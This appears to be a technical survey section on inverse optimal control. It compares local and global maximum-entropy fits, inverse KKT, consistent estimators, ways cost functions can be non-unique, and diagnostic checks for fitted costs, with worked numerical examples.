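Recent work on linear-quadratic games has added more realistic noise. *Inverse Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Differential Games* (Günther, Thömmes and colleagues, 2025) recovers every player's costs and the scale of the noise for tasks with a fixed end. *Infinite-Horizon Inverse Linear-Quadratic Differential Games with State- and Control-Dependent Noise* (Günther, Handwerker and colleagues, 2026) treats tasks without a fixed end in which the noise grows with the state and the controls. Its method assumes known dynamics, recorded controls for every player, and players who follow their equilibrium rules exactly. It returns every combination of costs consistent with the observed equilibrium, rather than a single estimate.

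The method first estimates each player's gain by regressing the controls on the states. With the gains fixed, the equilibrium conditions are linear in each player's cost weights, so the possible weights are the solutions of this linear system that also satisfy the sign requirements.

Their example has two players and one state variable. Player 1's cost has a weight Q on the squared state, R₁ on the player's own squared control and R₂ on the other player's. The true values are 2, 1 and 0.5. With R₁ fixed at 1 to set the scale, the equilibrium conditions reduce to

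Q + 1.46R₂ = 2.73.

A player with Q = 2.73 and R₂ = 0, who doesn't care about the other player's effort, behaves exactly like one with Q = 1.27 and R₂ = 1, who cares about it as much as their own. Günther and colleagues paired 1,000 possible cost functions for one player with 1,000 for the other, and all million pairs satisfied the equilibrium conditions to within rounding error.

More recordings of the same equilibrium would not resolve this ambiguity. Adding maximum entropy scatter to the player's controls would not help either, because these costs all predict the same amount of scatter. Recording the same player with a partner who responds differently would generally give a second equation, if the player's cost stays the same and both players have had time to adapt to each other.

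## Local and global optimality assumptions about the demonstrator

In the maximum entropy model, a demonstration is probable if its cost is low compared with the alternatives. A global method compares it with every feasible trajectory, so each route the person didn't take counts as evidence that the route has a higher cost. A local method compares it only with small variations, so it can learn from the fact that a driver didn't brake slightly later, but not from the fact that the driver didn't take a different road.

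If the cost has a single minimum, as in a linear-quadratic problem, every locally optimal trajectory is also globally optimal. Obstacles usually create several minima, and then choosing a method also means choosing whether to assume that the demonstrator's trajectories are globally optimal or only that they are locally optimal.

| Method | What counts as an alternative | What the demonstrator must have done |
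|---|---|---|
| Grid, or exact Z | Every trajectory | Weighed all routes, with costly errors being rare |
| Mixture over routes | Paths near the best one on each listed route | Weighed the listed routes |
| Local likelihood | Small variations of the demonstration | Refined one route |
| Random perturbations | Variations up to the size of the perturbations | Refined one route |
| Trajectories from an optimiser | Whatever the optimiser finds from its starting point | Depends on the optimiser |

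This assumption can change during a fit. The 2011 path integral algorithm starts with distorted copies of the demonstration, but it stops being purely local once it adds an optimised trajectory that passes an obstacle on the other side.

The argument for local methods is that people often refine a route without having compared it with others. Suppose a skilled driver takes a slow route. A global fit treats the faster road as one the driver rejected, and it may account for this by lowering the weight on travel time. If the driver didn't know about that road, the lower weight is wrong and also distorts predictions of how fast the driver will take the next bend. But if the driver knew both roads, the choice is strong evidence of what the driver wants, and a local fit ignores it.

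### A cost with two minima

Suppose a single control u determines on which side of an obstacle someone passes, at a cost of

c(u) = 5(u² − 1)² + bu.

The first term makes u = −1 and u = 1 equally good, and b determines which is better and by how much. The 5 is known, so b is the only weight to learn. If the true b is 1, the minima are at u ≈ −1.024 and u ≈ 0.974, and the one on the right has a cost two units higher. A maximum entropy demonstrator with b = 1 passes on the right 13% of the time.

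Suppose the only demonstration is at u = 0.974, the worse minimum. The curvature, 60u² − 20, doesn't depend on b, so the local likelihood peaks where the slope, 20u(u² − 1) + b, is zero. This gives b = 20u(1 − u²) ≈ 1, which is correct.

The global fit adjusts b until the average u under the model equals 0.974. At b = 1 the average is −0.74, and it reaches 0.974 only when b is about −2. The global fit gets the sign of b wrong because it assumes that someone who passes on the right prefers the right. A hundred more demonstrations at the same point would not change the estimate.

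The table adds some other demonstrations. The true b is 1 throughout.

| Demonstrated u | Local fit of b | Global fit of b |
|---|---|---|
| 0.974 (worse minimum) | 1 | −2 |
| −1.024 (better minimum) | 1 | 2.9 |
| One at each minimum | 1 | 0.03 |
| −0.9 and −1.1 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| −1.0 | 0 | 2.4 |

In the second row, the demonstrator compared the sides and chose the better one. The global fit now has the right sign but overshoots, because a demonstrator with b = 1 would sometimes pass on the right and this one never did. The standard error with a single demonstration is about 1.5, so an overshoot of this size is not unusual.

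The local fit is exactly right in the second row, but only because the demonstration lies at the minimum. In the fourth row, the demonstrator chooses the better side but lands a little to either side of −1. Taken alone, the control −0.9 implies b = −3.4, and −1.1 implies b = 4.6. The local likelihood weights each estimate by the inverse of the curvature at that control, so the flatter inner side counts for more and the combined estimate is negative. Noise causes this regularly because the valley is steeper on the outside, which makes noisy demonstrations lie further inwards on average. For a demonstrator with b = 1, demonstrations on the left average −0.98.

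The local fit ignores which side the demonstrator chooses. Suppose the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model with b = 1. Of 20 demonstrations, about 17 will pass on the left. This split carries 93% of the statistical information about b, and the exact positions within each side carry the other 7%. A global fit to the 20 demonstrations has a standard error of about 0.34. A fit that uses only the positions has a standard error of at least about 1.25, and it would need 14 times as many demonstrations to match the global fit's precision.

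An intermediate option is to learn route choice separately, as the Freiburg pedestrian model does, so that poor route choices don't distort the weights for motion within a route.

### Navigation with locally optimal examples

Levine and Koltun tested the two assumptions on a simulated point that moved across a plane in continuous steps. The true cost had the same form as in their tests on the planar arm. They gave the methods between 4 and 64 examples and repeated each test eight times with random starting positions.

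The demonstrations were either globally or locally optimal. The globally optimal ones came from solving the task on a grid and then refining the path with a continuous optimiser. The locally optimal ones came from starting the optimiser from random actions and keeping whatever minimum it reached.

They scored each learned cost as in the arm tests, using globally optimal paths from new starting positions. This is a demanding test for a local method, because a cost that is accurate near the examples could still produce a quite different globally optimal path.

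Both versions of the local method converged to the correct behaviour with either kind of example. The grid-based maximum entropy method did not converge with the locally optimal examples, however many it received. It also had discretization error, but it used the same grid with the globally optimal examples, so discretization alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

The third row of the two-minimum table suggests that the error arises because an optimiser started at random ends up in the worse minimum about as often as in the better one. A global method then estimates that the demonstrator has little preference between the two, and more examples only make that estimate more certain.

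These results show that the local method works when its assumption holds, but the test was built to satisfy that assumption. An optimiser that runs to convergence produces examples with almost no slope and no noise. The random starts also made the choice of route unrelated to its cost, which is close to the worst case for a global method. A real driver probably picks the better route more often than chance but not always, and the test didn't include such demonstrators. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that when examples are globally optimal, methods that exploit this can learn more from each one.

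### Different kinds of error

"Suboptimal" covers several kinds of behaviour, and they affect the fits differently.

If the demonstrator's deviations are random and follow exp(−c), the exact global fit is the right one, and its estimate improves with more data. The local fit is equally good in a linear-quadratic problem but can be biased in other problems, as with the controls −0.9 and −1.1.

Someone who misjudges the position of a cup will miss it in the same direction every time, and a badly calibrated camera has the same effect on the recording. Averaging doesn't remove this consistent bias, so it appears as a preference in both the local and global fits. The local fit can be extremely sensitive to it. In the two-minimum example, shifting the demonstration from −1.024 to −1.0 lowers the local estimate from 1 to 0. The global estimate only drops from 2.9 to 2.4, because it depends mostly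 on which side the demonstration is on.

**Hesitation and replanning.** A person might turn a joint in one minimum-jerk movement, or stop halfway, perhaps because someone spoke, and cover the same distance in two equal minimum-jerk movements within the same total time. Stopping leaves the summed squared velocity unchanged but makes the summed squared acceleration four times as large and the summed squared jerk sixteen times as large.

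A global fit that matches these features will imply that the person cares less about acceleration than about velocity. For a local fit, any cost that penalises acceleration has a steep slope around the stop. The fit reduces this slope by shrinking all the weights, which makes the person look erratic, or by shifting weight to features that the stop hardly affects.

Replanning causes a similar problem. If someone starts towards one cup and then switches to another, each part may be optimal for the goal at the time, but the whole movement is not optimal for either goal. The fit uses only the final goal, so it treats the first part as evidence that the person prefers detours. Splitting the recording where the person stopped or changed goals helps, if that moment is visible.

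Both global and local fits can mistake a constraint for a preference. For example, if a brace keeps someone's elbow from bending past a right angle and the model doesn't include the brace, a global fit treats every movement with a more bent elbow as an option the person rejected. A local fit starts from a cost that would fall if the elbow bent past the limit, and adjusts the weights until it no longer would. Both infer a preference for a straighter arm and will mispredict the person's movements once the brace comes off.

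### Using only the optimality conditions

Constraints are the main reason for inverse KKT, the method of Englert and colleagues. It takes its name from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which every constrained optimum satisfies under mild assumptions. The first one says that

∇c + Jᵀλ = 0,

where ∇c is the gradient of the cost with respect to the trajectory, J contains the derivatives of the active constraints, and λ says how hard each constraint pushes back. The cost may therefore still slope downhill at an optimum, but only in directions that a constraint blocks.

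The method evaluates the left-hand side at the recorded trajectory and looks for the weights that make its squared length as small as possible. For any given weights, the best λ has a formula. Substituting it removes the part of the gradient that the constraints can balance and leaves

minimise wᵀΛw, subject to w ≥ 0 and Σwᵢ = 1,

where w holds the weights and Λ is a matrix computed once from the demonstrations. This is a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle quickly. The method never has to compute an optimal trajectory during the fit.

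Earlier, a control with cost θ(u − 2)² + u² and an upper limit of 1 misled methods that ignore the limit into returning θ = 1. Inverse KKT includes the limit, so its error is zero for every θ, which correctly signals that the demonstration doesn't determine the weight. (The formula for λ doesn't enforce its sign. Doing so would reveal that θ is at least 1.)

Inverse KKT is local, like the likelihood of Levine and Koltun, but it leaves out the curvature. In the two-minimum example it gives b = 0.6 for the pair −0.9 and −1.1, which is closer to the truth than the local likelihood's −0.6. But the slope is also zero at the top of the hill between the minima. For b = 1, a demonstration at u = 0.05 is the worst choice in its neighbourhood, yet inverse KKT still returns b = 1 with no error. The local likelihood doesn't exist there because the curvature is negative, so the researcher can at least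 tell that something is wrong.

Englert and colleagues compared inverse KKT with the local likelihood on a simulated point that had to touch a line on its way to a goal. They trained on four motions and tested on eight. Inverse KKT had a lower total error on the test motions (0.47 versus 0.65), but the local likelihood had a lower error on the training motions (0.015 versus 0.027). With so few motions, neither difference means much. The difference was clearer for the contact, which inverse KKT treated as a constraint and met to within rounding error, while the local likelihood had to treat it as a cost and missed the line by about 0.001.

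Noise in the demonstrations is a much bigger problem. In another test, Englert and colleagues simulated a seven-joint arm reaching for a target, added Gaussian noise to the optimal demonstrations, and averaged the results over 100 random seeds. The error in the weights grew steadily with the noise. Once the noise's standard deviation exceeded 0.00002, the arm no longer came within a centimetre of the target. Independent noise at each time step is a harsh test, since computing accelerations from positions amplifies it. Even so, they conclude that the method should only be used with optimal demonstrations.

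### Why more data may not help

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, study two established methods that choose the parameters under which the recorded decisions come closest to satisfying optimality conditions. They prove that when the decisions are noisy, the estimates can converge to the wrong values as the data grow, even for convex problems.

The last step of the scalar linear-quadratic example shows how. The cost is (x + u)² + ru² with a true r of 1, so the best control is −x/2. Suppose the starting error x is 2 or −2 equally often, and the recorded control deviates from its best value with variance 0.25. The condition for an optimum is x + u + ru = 0. Minimising its average squared violation gives

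r = −E[u(x + u)] / E[u²] = (2 − 1.25) / 1.25 = 0.6.

The noise adds 0.25 to the average of u², which appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the estimate would not reach 1 even with unlimited data. The result also depends on how we fix the scale. If the two weights must sum to one, as in inverse KKT, the estimate happens to be right. But if we measure effort in units that make its feature four times larger, the same procedure gives r = 0.74.

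Aswani and colleagues explain that these methods minimise the wrong error, because they measure how suboptimal the recorded decision looks rather than how far noise has shifted it. *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017) finds that such estimators can also be inconsistent when the decisions themselves are suboptimal.

The remedy is to predict the decision and compare it with the recording. In the example, this means choosing r so that −x/(1 + r) is as close as possible to u on average. This gives r = 1, because zero-mean noise in u cancels. Aswani and colleagues prove that this approach is consistent for convex problems under regularity conditions. They distinguish convergence to the best predictions the model can make from convergence to the true parameters, which also requires a correct model and different decisions for different parameters. A robot that has to avoid a co-worker's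 arm needs only the first guarantee.

However, finding the best parameters with this remedy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. One of their two algorithms searches the parameter space directly and is practical for at most four or five parameters.

### Comparing predicted and recorded motion

Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues (2015), in *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control*, apply the same idea to robot arms. They point out that it is hard to give accurate demonstrations on a robot with many joints, because guiding the arm by hand is awkward and produces jerky motion. It makes little sense to look for a cost function that the jerks minimise.

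Their method is a version of the classical nested one. It scores each optimised trajectory by its squared distance from the demonstration, measured at several points on the arm and hand. The outer search uses these scores to propose better weights. It uses CMA-ES, which tries random variations and needs no derivatives, so the weights can enter the cost in any way and the score can be anything the researcher can compute.

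This makes partial demonstrations usable. In one experiment, the researchers sketched only the path of the hand around an obstacle, with 24 sketches for each of two styles, and tested the learned weights on sketches held out from training. The weights learned for each style reproduced it better than random weights or the other style's weights did. Adding elbow height to the score lowered the elbow, including on the test sketches. In another experiment, they showed only where to grasp an object 60 cm tall, and the robot's own grasp came within a few millimetres of that position.

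The method should also tolerate hesitation better than feature matching. The reach with a stop in the middle has four times the squared acceleration of the smooth reach, but its position never differs from the smooth one by more than 19% of the total distance. The stop adds to the error under any weights, so it has less influence on which weights fit best.

The robot experiments don't show whether the weights are right, because they measure only how well the motion matches the demonstration. Doerr and colleagues compared their approach, direct loss minimisation, with maximum likelihood on a simple two-dimensional Gaussian. Their approach tended to improve faster at first, but maximum likelihood converged slightly faster towards the end. The Gaussian could represent the demonstrations exactly, so the comparison gives little evidence about poor demonstrations.

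The approach also inherits an optimality assumption from its inner solver. In the two-minimum example with a demonstration at 0.974, a local solver that starts on the right reproduces the demonstration exactly when b = 1. A global solver doesn't predict 0.974 for any b. Its closest prediction is just above 1, when b is just below zero. The same score therefore leads to different weights depending on whether the solver can reach the other minimum.

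Repeatedly solving for a trajectory also takes time. Englert and colleagues tried a similar nested search with CMA on a simulated robot hand sliding a box across a table. The search took nearly two hours, compared with 49 seconds for inverse KKT, and its trajectories were further from the demonstrations. Those demonstrations were synthetic, so the test doesn't show which method would do better on noisy ones.

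### When estimates converge to the true cost

Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, obtain a guarantee for nonlinear problems without a nested search. They consider tasks without a fixed end, with a discount factor γ. For each state x and control u, define

ψ(x, u) = θ·φ(x, u) + γE[V(x′)] − V(x),

where φ contains the features, V(x) is the lowest expected cost from x onwards and x′ is the next state. Then ψ is the price of a mistake: how much more it costs to apply u now and act optimally afterwards than to act optimally from the start. It is zero for an optimal control and positive for any other.

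The method chooses weights θ and a function V to minimise the average ψ over the demonstrations, while keeping ψ non-negative for every possible state and control. Requiring ψ to integrate to at least one excludes the all-zero solution. The method approximates the unknown functions with polynomials and keeps ψ non-negative by building it from sums of squares. The resulting problem is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum. This matters because consistency proofs usually apply to the best solution of the fitting problem, which a local search may not find.

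This method is global because it requires ψ to be non-negative everywhere. In the two-minimum example, a demonstration at the better minimum gives b = 1. No positive b could make the right side optimal, so a demonstration at the worse minimum gives b = 0, where the two sides tie.

Wang and colleagues prove that the demonstrator's behaviour becomes optimal under the estimated cost as the number of demonstrations and the polynomial degrees grow. The proof requires the following:

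- The dynamics are known, including the distribution of any noise in them.
- The true cost is a weighted sum of the given features.
- The demonstrator follows a deterministic, globally optimal policy.
- The starting states cover the whole state space.
- The recordings contain no measurement error.

Even then, the weights converge to the true ones only if no other weights, apart from rescaled versions, explain the same behaviour. For example, if the best control is always zero, the costs u² and u⁴ are both consistent with it.

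In a simulated inverted pendulum, the error in the weights levelled off at about 5% after roughly 100 samples, and at about 2% with higher-degree polynomials. More data can't remove the approximation error. Raising the degree reduces it, but the computation grows quickly. The pendulum has two state variables and one control, while a seven-joint arm has 21 variables, and a degree-six polynomial in 21 variables has 296,010 coefficients.

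The follow-up by Wang, Ringh and Zhang (2026), *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems*, allows for measurement error if the error has a known distribution and is independent of the motion. The fit uses the data only through averages of powers and products of the states and controls, and the known noise can be removed from these averages. In the scalar example, if the variance of 0.25 came from the sensor, subtracting it from the average of u² would change the violation-minimising estimate to (2 − 1)/1 = 1, the correct value.

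They tested this on 100 simulated linear systems with 256 trajectories each. States and controls ranged from −1 to 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.05 on both. After they scaled the vector of three weights to unit length, the errors in the two state weights had standard deviations of 0.0065 and 0.0115. The theorem again guarantees only that the optimality gap vanishes.

Calibration can reveal how noisy a camera is, but not how much of a person's scatter is unintended. Unlike measurement error, tremor also moves the arm and so affects everything that follows. Wang and colleagues rightly object that the maximum entropy distribution is a strong assumption about behaviour that doesn't always hold. But assuming that an expert always makes the globally optimal choice is also strong, and probably less realistic for human reaches. If the demonstrator does draw trajectories from exp(−c)/Z, and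 the features distinguish between different weights, then maximising the exact likelihood also converges to the true weights, including their scale, which the consistency results for optimal experts leave undetermined.

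## Checking a fitted cost and tracing failures

Consistency proofs assume that the features, the dynamics and the model of the demonstrator are correct. With real recordings nobody knows the true weights, so one has to check a fit indirectly. It makes sense to start with the quick checks, because a fit that fails one of them isn't worth testing on new data.

### Recovering known weights

One can test the fitting procedure by choosing some weights, simulating demonstrations with them, and fitting the simulated data as if the weights were unknown. The simulated recordings should match the real ones in number, duration, sampling rate and filtering. They also need scatter, since perfectly optimal demonstrations make the weights grow without limit. A linear-quadratic problem is a good first test.

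For nonlinear problems, it matters how the scatter in the test data is generated. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that*, a draft textbook chapter, compares two samplers for a self-driving car. One draws the controls from a single Gaussian approximation around the best trajectory. The road's edges don't affect that trajectory, so they don't affect the Gaussian either, and the samples drift further and further sideways. The other sampler solves the control problem again after every step. The edges strongly affect its samples, which split into two lanes. Test data from the first sampler would make a single-Gaussian fit look better than it is.

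Bečanović and colleagues ran a recovery test on a simulated two-joint arm with five features. They added noise of 0.1 to 10 degrees to the joint angles and fitted one noisy recording at a time. The recovered trajectory was a median of 2.4 degrees from the true one. The recovered weights were also close to the true ones at most noise levels, but at some levels the weights were wrong even though the trajectory matched. The researchers blame correlated features such as joint velocity and jerk, whose weights can change a lot just to fit the noise slightly better.

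With human data, a researcher would have seen only the good match. If the fit doesn't recover the weights in simulation, the cost may still be useful for prediction, but one shouldn't interpret its weights. The test is also worth repeating with deliberate mistakes in the model, such as a forearm that is 10% too heavy.

### Slopes and curvature at the real demonstrations

The next check uses the gradient g and Hessian H of the fitted cost at each real demonstration. Comparing g with finite differences catches indexing errors. The step −H⁻¹g should lead to a local minimum, and the quadratic approximation predicts that it lowers the cost by ½gᵀH⁻¹g. Computing the cost after the step tests this prediction. In the earlier example with cost θu⁴, the predicted drop is 67% of the demonstration's cost and the actual drop is 80%. The fitted weight there was three times too large, so even a moderate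 disagreement is a warning.

A negative eigenvalue of H indicates a ridge or saddle, and a very small positive one indicates a very wide local Gaussian. If torques are in newton metres, an eigenvalue of 0.0001 implies a standard deviation of 100 newton metres, far more than anyone uses in a relaxed reach. Negative entries in the state cost matrix Q are less worrying. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (2022) shows that a problem with such entries can still have a unique optimum, so H is the matrix to check rather than Q.

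The gradients also show which weights the data can determine. If the columns of a matrix G are the gradients of the individual features, then g = Gθ. A noise-free optimal demonstration should have g = 0 for only one combination of weights, up to scale, so G should have one singular value of zero. If two values are near zero, two combinations both make the demonstration nearly optimal. If none is near zero, the noise may be too large or a feature may be missing. *On the Reliability of Inverse Optimal Control* develops this kind of analysis for constrained problems and tests it against known weights at several noise levels.

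### Refitting

Fits from different starting points should agree if the likelihood is concave. If they reach the same likelihood with different weights, the likelihood has a flat ridge. If they reach different likelihoods, either the likelihood has local maxima or the optimiser stopped too early.

Refitting on subsets of the data shows how much the weights depend on particular recordings. It is best to leave out every reach by a given person or from a given starting posture, because reaches by one person from one posture are similar. If the fit uses sampled trajectories, one should also refit with a different random seed.

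These checks require a fast method. On their simulated arm, Bečanović and colleagues needed 8.2 seconds for a nested fit and 0.55 seconds for a version that solves for the weights and the trajectory together. A hundred refits would take about 14 minutes with the nested method and one minute with the other. Mehrdad and colleagues note that nested fits often take several days, which makes a hundred refits impractical.

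### Comparing predictions with held-out data

The next check is to optimise the learned cost and compare the result with held-out demonstrations. Bečanović and colleagues point out that researchers rarely do this after fitting weights to optimality conditions. Such fits need the check because they can produce a cost for which the demonstration is a maximum instead of a minimum. Running the optimiser from both the recorded trajectory and a neutral guess, such as a straight line, can reveal a lower minimum elsewhere.

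Trajectory error is the easiest measure to understand, but it is hard to judge without a reference. The average of the same person's other reaches from the same posture is a good reference, since a single prediction can hardly do much better. Averages over joints can also mislead. In the 2026 reaching study by Mehrdad and colleagues, the cost shared by all 15 people reduced the average elbow error from 17.3 to 12.7 degrees, but the shoulder error only from 14.1 to 12.4. Its shoulder error was no lower than that of the fixed weights in three of the five postures.

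Held-out likelihood can detect weights with the wrong overall scale, which trajectory error can't. In a linear-quadratic model, weights that are ten times too large lower the log-likelihood by an average of 3.3 per control value, and weights that are ten times too small lower it by 0.7. Likelihoods are comparable only between models that use the same coordinates, sampling rate and approximation of Z.

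An exact fit without a penalty leaves no feature mismatch on the training data, so the mismatch is informative only on held-out data or when Z is approximate. Dividing each feature's mismatch by its standard error shows which mismatches are too large to be due to chance. A small mismatch doesn't prove that the distribution has the right shape, since the Gaussian whose most probable path went through an obstacle matched the features perfectly.

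In simulation, one can also measure loss, which is how much the predicted trajectory's true cost exceeds the minimum. Near the optimum, loss grows with the square of the deviation, so a visibly different motion can still have a small loss. Like trajectory error, loss does not measure the scale of the fitted cost.

### Changing the task

A cost that predicts the recorded task well may fail in a new one, so one should also move the start, the goal or the obstacles and compare the predictions with recordings of people in the new situation. Mehrdad and colleagues fitted their shared cost to reaches from all five postures, so their results don't show how well it would predict reaches from a sixth. A first test would be to fit the cost to four postures and predict reaches from the fifth.

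A learned cost can be compared with a rule that copies the recorded controls without learning a cost. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* makes this comparison for a simulated controller that plans ten steps ahead, applies the first control and replans. It fits a cost and a linear rule to the same eight pairs of states and controls, then tests both on 1,000 new states with the planning horizon shortened to four or two steps. The mean errors in the predicted control were 0.16 and 0.38 with the learned cost, about four fifths lower than the 0.70 and 1.86 with the linear rule. In tests on an inverted pendulum, Wang and colleagues also found that controllers from a learned cost handled new conditions and errors in the dynamics better than copied controllers did.

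In the receding-horizon test, the learned state cost reproduced every recorded control but was still about 11% away from the true one. The data were exact, so this remaining error did not come from noise.

### Different costs, same controller

A point on a line shows how this happens. Its position p and velocity v change according to p′ = p + v and v′ = v + u. Consider a long task with two possible costs per step:

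p² + v² + u²

p² + pv + 1.5v² + u²

The second cost has an extra pv + 0.5v², which equals half of p′² − p². When these extra terms are summed over the movement, everything cancels except half the difference between the final and initial squared positions. The starting position is fixed and the point ends at zero, so the two costs differ only by a constant. Both give the rule u = −0.42p − 1.24v.

The two costs also predict the same scatter, because adding a constant to the cost of every trajectory doesn't change exp(−c)/Z. Every measure of fit therefore gives the same result for both, and more recordings of the same task won't distinguish them. A shorter planning horizon would distinguish them. If the point is at rest at p = 1 and the controller plans only one step ahead, the first cost produces no push and the second produces a push of −0.2.

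Let D be any symmetric matrix with DB = 0. Changing Q to Q + D − AᵀDA leaves the controller and its scatter unchanged, as long as the new Q is a valid cost. With n states and m controls, D has (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 free entries, which is 3 for a linearised two-joint arm and 28 for a seven-joint arm. If A is invertible, no other change to the cost leaves both the controller and the scatter unchanged in a long task, because the scatter determines R. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (2023) gives the exact conditions under which two state costs produce the same controller when the cost is averaged over time.

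A convex program can find the whole set of equivalent costs. Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, first estimate the gain K and the closed-loop matrix F = A − BK from recordings. They then choose R and look for a positive semidefinite Q and a positive definite P that satisfy

(R + BᵀPB)K = BᵀPA

P = Q + KᵀRK + FᵀPF.

Both equations are linear in P and Q, so a standard solver can handle them. You don't need to choose R in a maximum entropy fit, because the covariance Σ of the controls adds another linear equation, R + BᵀPB = ½Σ⁻¹.

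Nguyen and Dao look for one solution, but minimising and then maximising a single weight under the same conditions gives the range of values it can take. For the point on a line, the weight on v² can be anywhere from 0.38 to 2.62. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting whichever value the optimiser found. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) proves that, for tasks with a fixed end, the possible state costs form a closed, bounded and convex set, so the range for those tasks is always finite.

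The program may also have no solution. In one test, the estimated gain was wrong by 2.5, more than the size of the true gain, and no cost satisfied the equations. Nguyen and Dao offer relaxed versions for such cases, but their signs need checking. As printed, one residual adds two terms that it should subtract, and a later constraint forces Q to be zero or negative.

Sometimes no standard quadratic cost makes the demonstrator's gain optimal, even when the gain is correct. In one example, two states each halve at every step, and the control affects only the first. A controller that ignores the first state but responds to the second is stable, yet no cost of the form xᵀQx + uᵀRu makes it optimal. Adding products of states and controls to the cost solves this, but then any rule u = −Kx is optimal for some cost, because it minimises ‖u + Kx‖², which has this more general form. A perfect fit is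 therefore no longer evidence that the demonstrator was minimising anything.

### What would make the cost unique

The simplest way to remove the ambiguity is to restrict the form of the cost, though this helps only if the true cost has that form. For the point on a line, allowing only p², v² and u² excludes the second candidate and makes the weights unique.

A fixed end time also helps. Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give conditions under which the resulting time-varying gain determines the control, state and final costs together. Yu, Ni and Jiang (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics*, also treat the dynamics as unknown. They assume that the final cost is a known multiple of the running state cost, and provide three numbers to compute from the data:

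- how well the recorded states cover all directions
- how much the gain varies over time, which is needed to separate A from B
- how much any change of unit size in the cost must violate the optimality conditions

If the second and third numbers are positive and the starting states cover all directions, the dynamics and the cost are unique once the scale is fixed. If any of the three numbers is close to zero, small errors in the recordings can cause large errors in the result.

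For a controller that always applies the same linear rule, the receding-horizon paper proves that a noise-free recording adds no information if its state is a weighted sum of earlier recorded states. In its example with two state variables, two recordings with independent states are enough to determine the rule, and the other six are redundant. If the recordings are noisy, the redundant ones still help because averaging reduces the effect of the noise. For noise-free recordings, the same result guarantees exact predictions at any weighted sum of the recorded states, even if the learned cost is wrong. At other states, the error grows at most in proportion to their distance from these sums.

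### Finding unusual demonstrations

A fitted model can also identify recordings that don't fit it. The draft chapter suggests scoring a demonstration by its cost minus the lowest possible cost, which requires only a planner. The local approximation gives a similar score, ½gᵀH⁻¹g, without planning. Under the model, gᵀH⁻¹g has a mean of d, the number of control values, and a standard deviation of √(2d). For a two-joint arm with 200 time steps, the mean is 400 and the standard deviation is about 28, so a value of 500 would be very unusual. Smooth recordings contain fewer independent deviations, so comparing each demonstration with the others is safer than comparing it with these theoretical values.

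The full local likelihood is less suitable for this purpose because it also contains ½log|H|, which can make a demonstration look unlikely when the cost is merely flat around it.

The linear-quadratic recursion shows when the unusual behaviour occurred. Its term sᵀS⁻¹s measures how far the control at one time step is from the best response to the current state. For two joints, it should average 2 and exceed 13.8 only once in a thousand steps. The chapter gives the example of finding hard braking by looking for controls three standard deviations below the expected acceleration. It reports no experiments that show how reliable this is.

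A driver who smoothly follows a poor route has a low local score, because no small change would help, but a high cost compared with the best route. A driver who swerves on the best route scores high on both. An unusual demonstration also affects the weights, so it is best scored using weights fitted to the other demonstrations. If many demonstrations look unusual at the same place, the model is probably missing a feature there.

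### From symptom to remedy

Several problems look alike at first, so it is worth running the test before applying the remedy.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights grow without limit | Demonstrations are almost perfectly optimal, or all comparison trajectories cost more | Multiply all the weights by ten and see whether the likelihood rises | Add cheaper comparison trajectories, or fix the scale and don't interpret it |
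| All weights shrink towards zero | The fit compares noisy demonstrations only with optimal trajectories | Compare the cost of each demonstration with the optimum | Include the scatter in the model, or fix the scale |
| Hessian is indefinite | A demonstration lies on a ridge of the trial cost | Run a Cholesky test on each demonstration separately | Start with extra curvature and remove it gradually; if one recording still fails, use a sampling method |
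| Good reproduction, poor transfer | Equivalent costs, correlated features or a missing feature | Find the range of each weight that fits equally well; leave out one condition at a time | Record more varied tasks, restrict the cost or add the missing feature |
| Results change with the sampling noise | Too few samples, or perturbations of the wrong size | Change the seed, then double the number of samples | Use smoother perturbations, importance weights or optimised trajectories |
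| Predicted motion runs between two routes | One Gaussian covers both routes | Fit the demonstrations on each side separately | Use one Gaussian per route, or model the choice of route separately |
| The learned cost's optimum is far from the demonstration | Another valley is lower, the demonstration is a saddle, or a constraint is missing | Start the optimiser at the demonstration and elsewhere, then compare the costs | Add the distant optimum to the comparisons, add the constraint, or keep the route fixed |

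Keeping the route fixed is only appropriate if the person never considered the other route.

*Inverse Optimal Control as an Errors-in-Variables Problem* (Rickenbach, Scampicchio and Zeilinger, 2024) addresses noisy recordings of constrained tasks by combining several imperfect demonstrations and treating the errors as part of the estimation problem.

### Choosing a method

The dynamics and the number of routes usually rule out most methods. The fastest remaining method is a sensible first choice because it leaves time for refits and transfer tests. In the table, "solver" means a program that finds the lowest-cost trajectory for given weights.

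| Method | Dynamics | Derivatives | Routes | Demonstrations | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear-quadratic | Linear | None | One | Can be noisy | Very low |
| Grid | Any, with up to about four state variables | None | All | Can be noisy, but route choices must reflect cost | Grows exponentially with dimension |
| Local likelihood | Known and smooth | First and second | One per demonstration | Close to a local optimum | Low |
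| Inverse KKT | Known, with constraints | First | One per demonstration | Almost free of noise | Low |
| Random perturbations | Known well enough to compute the features | None | One per demonstration | Close to a local optimum | Low |
| Optimised comparison trajectories | Known | Those the solver needs | Those the solver finds | Can be noisy if the scale doesn't matter | Moderate |
| One Gaussian per route | Known and smooth | First and second | Several, if listed | Can be noisy | Moderate, grows with the number of routes |
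| Langevin sampling | Known and smooth | First | Several, if started on each | Can be noisy | Moderate to high |
| Receding-horizon matching | Simulator | None | Those within the planning horizon | States are enough | High |
| Guided cost learning | Unknown, but the system can be run | First and second, of the cost | Usually one | Can be noisy | High, plus time on the system |
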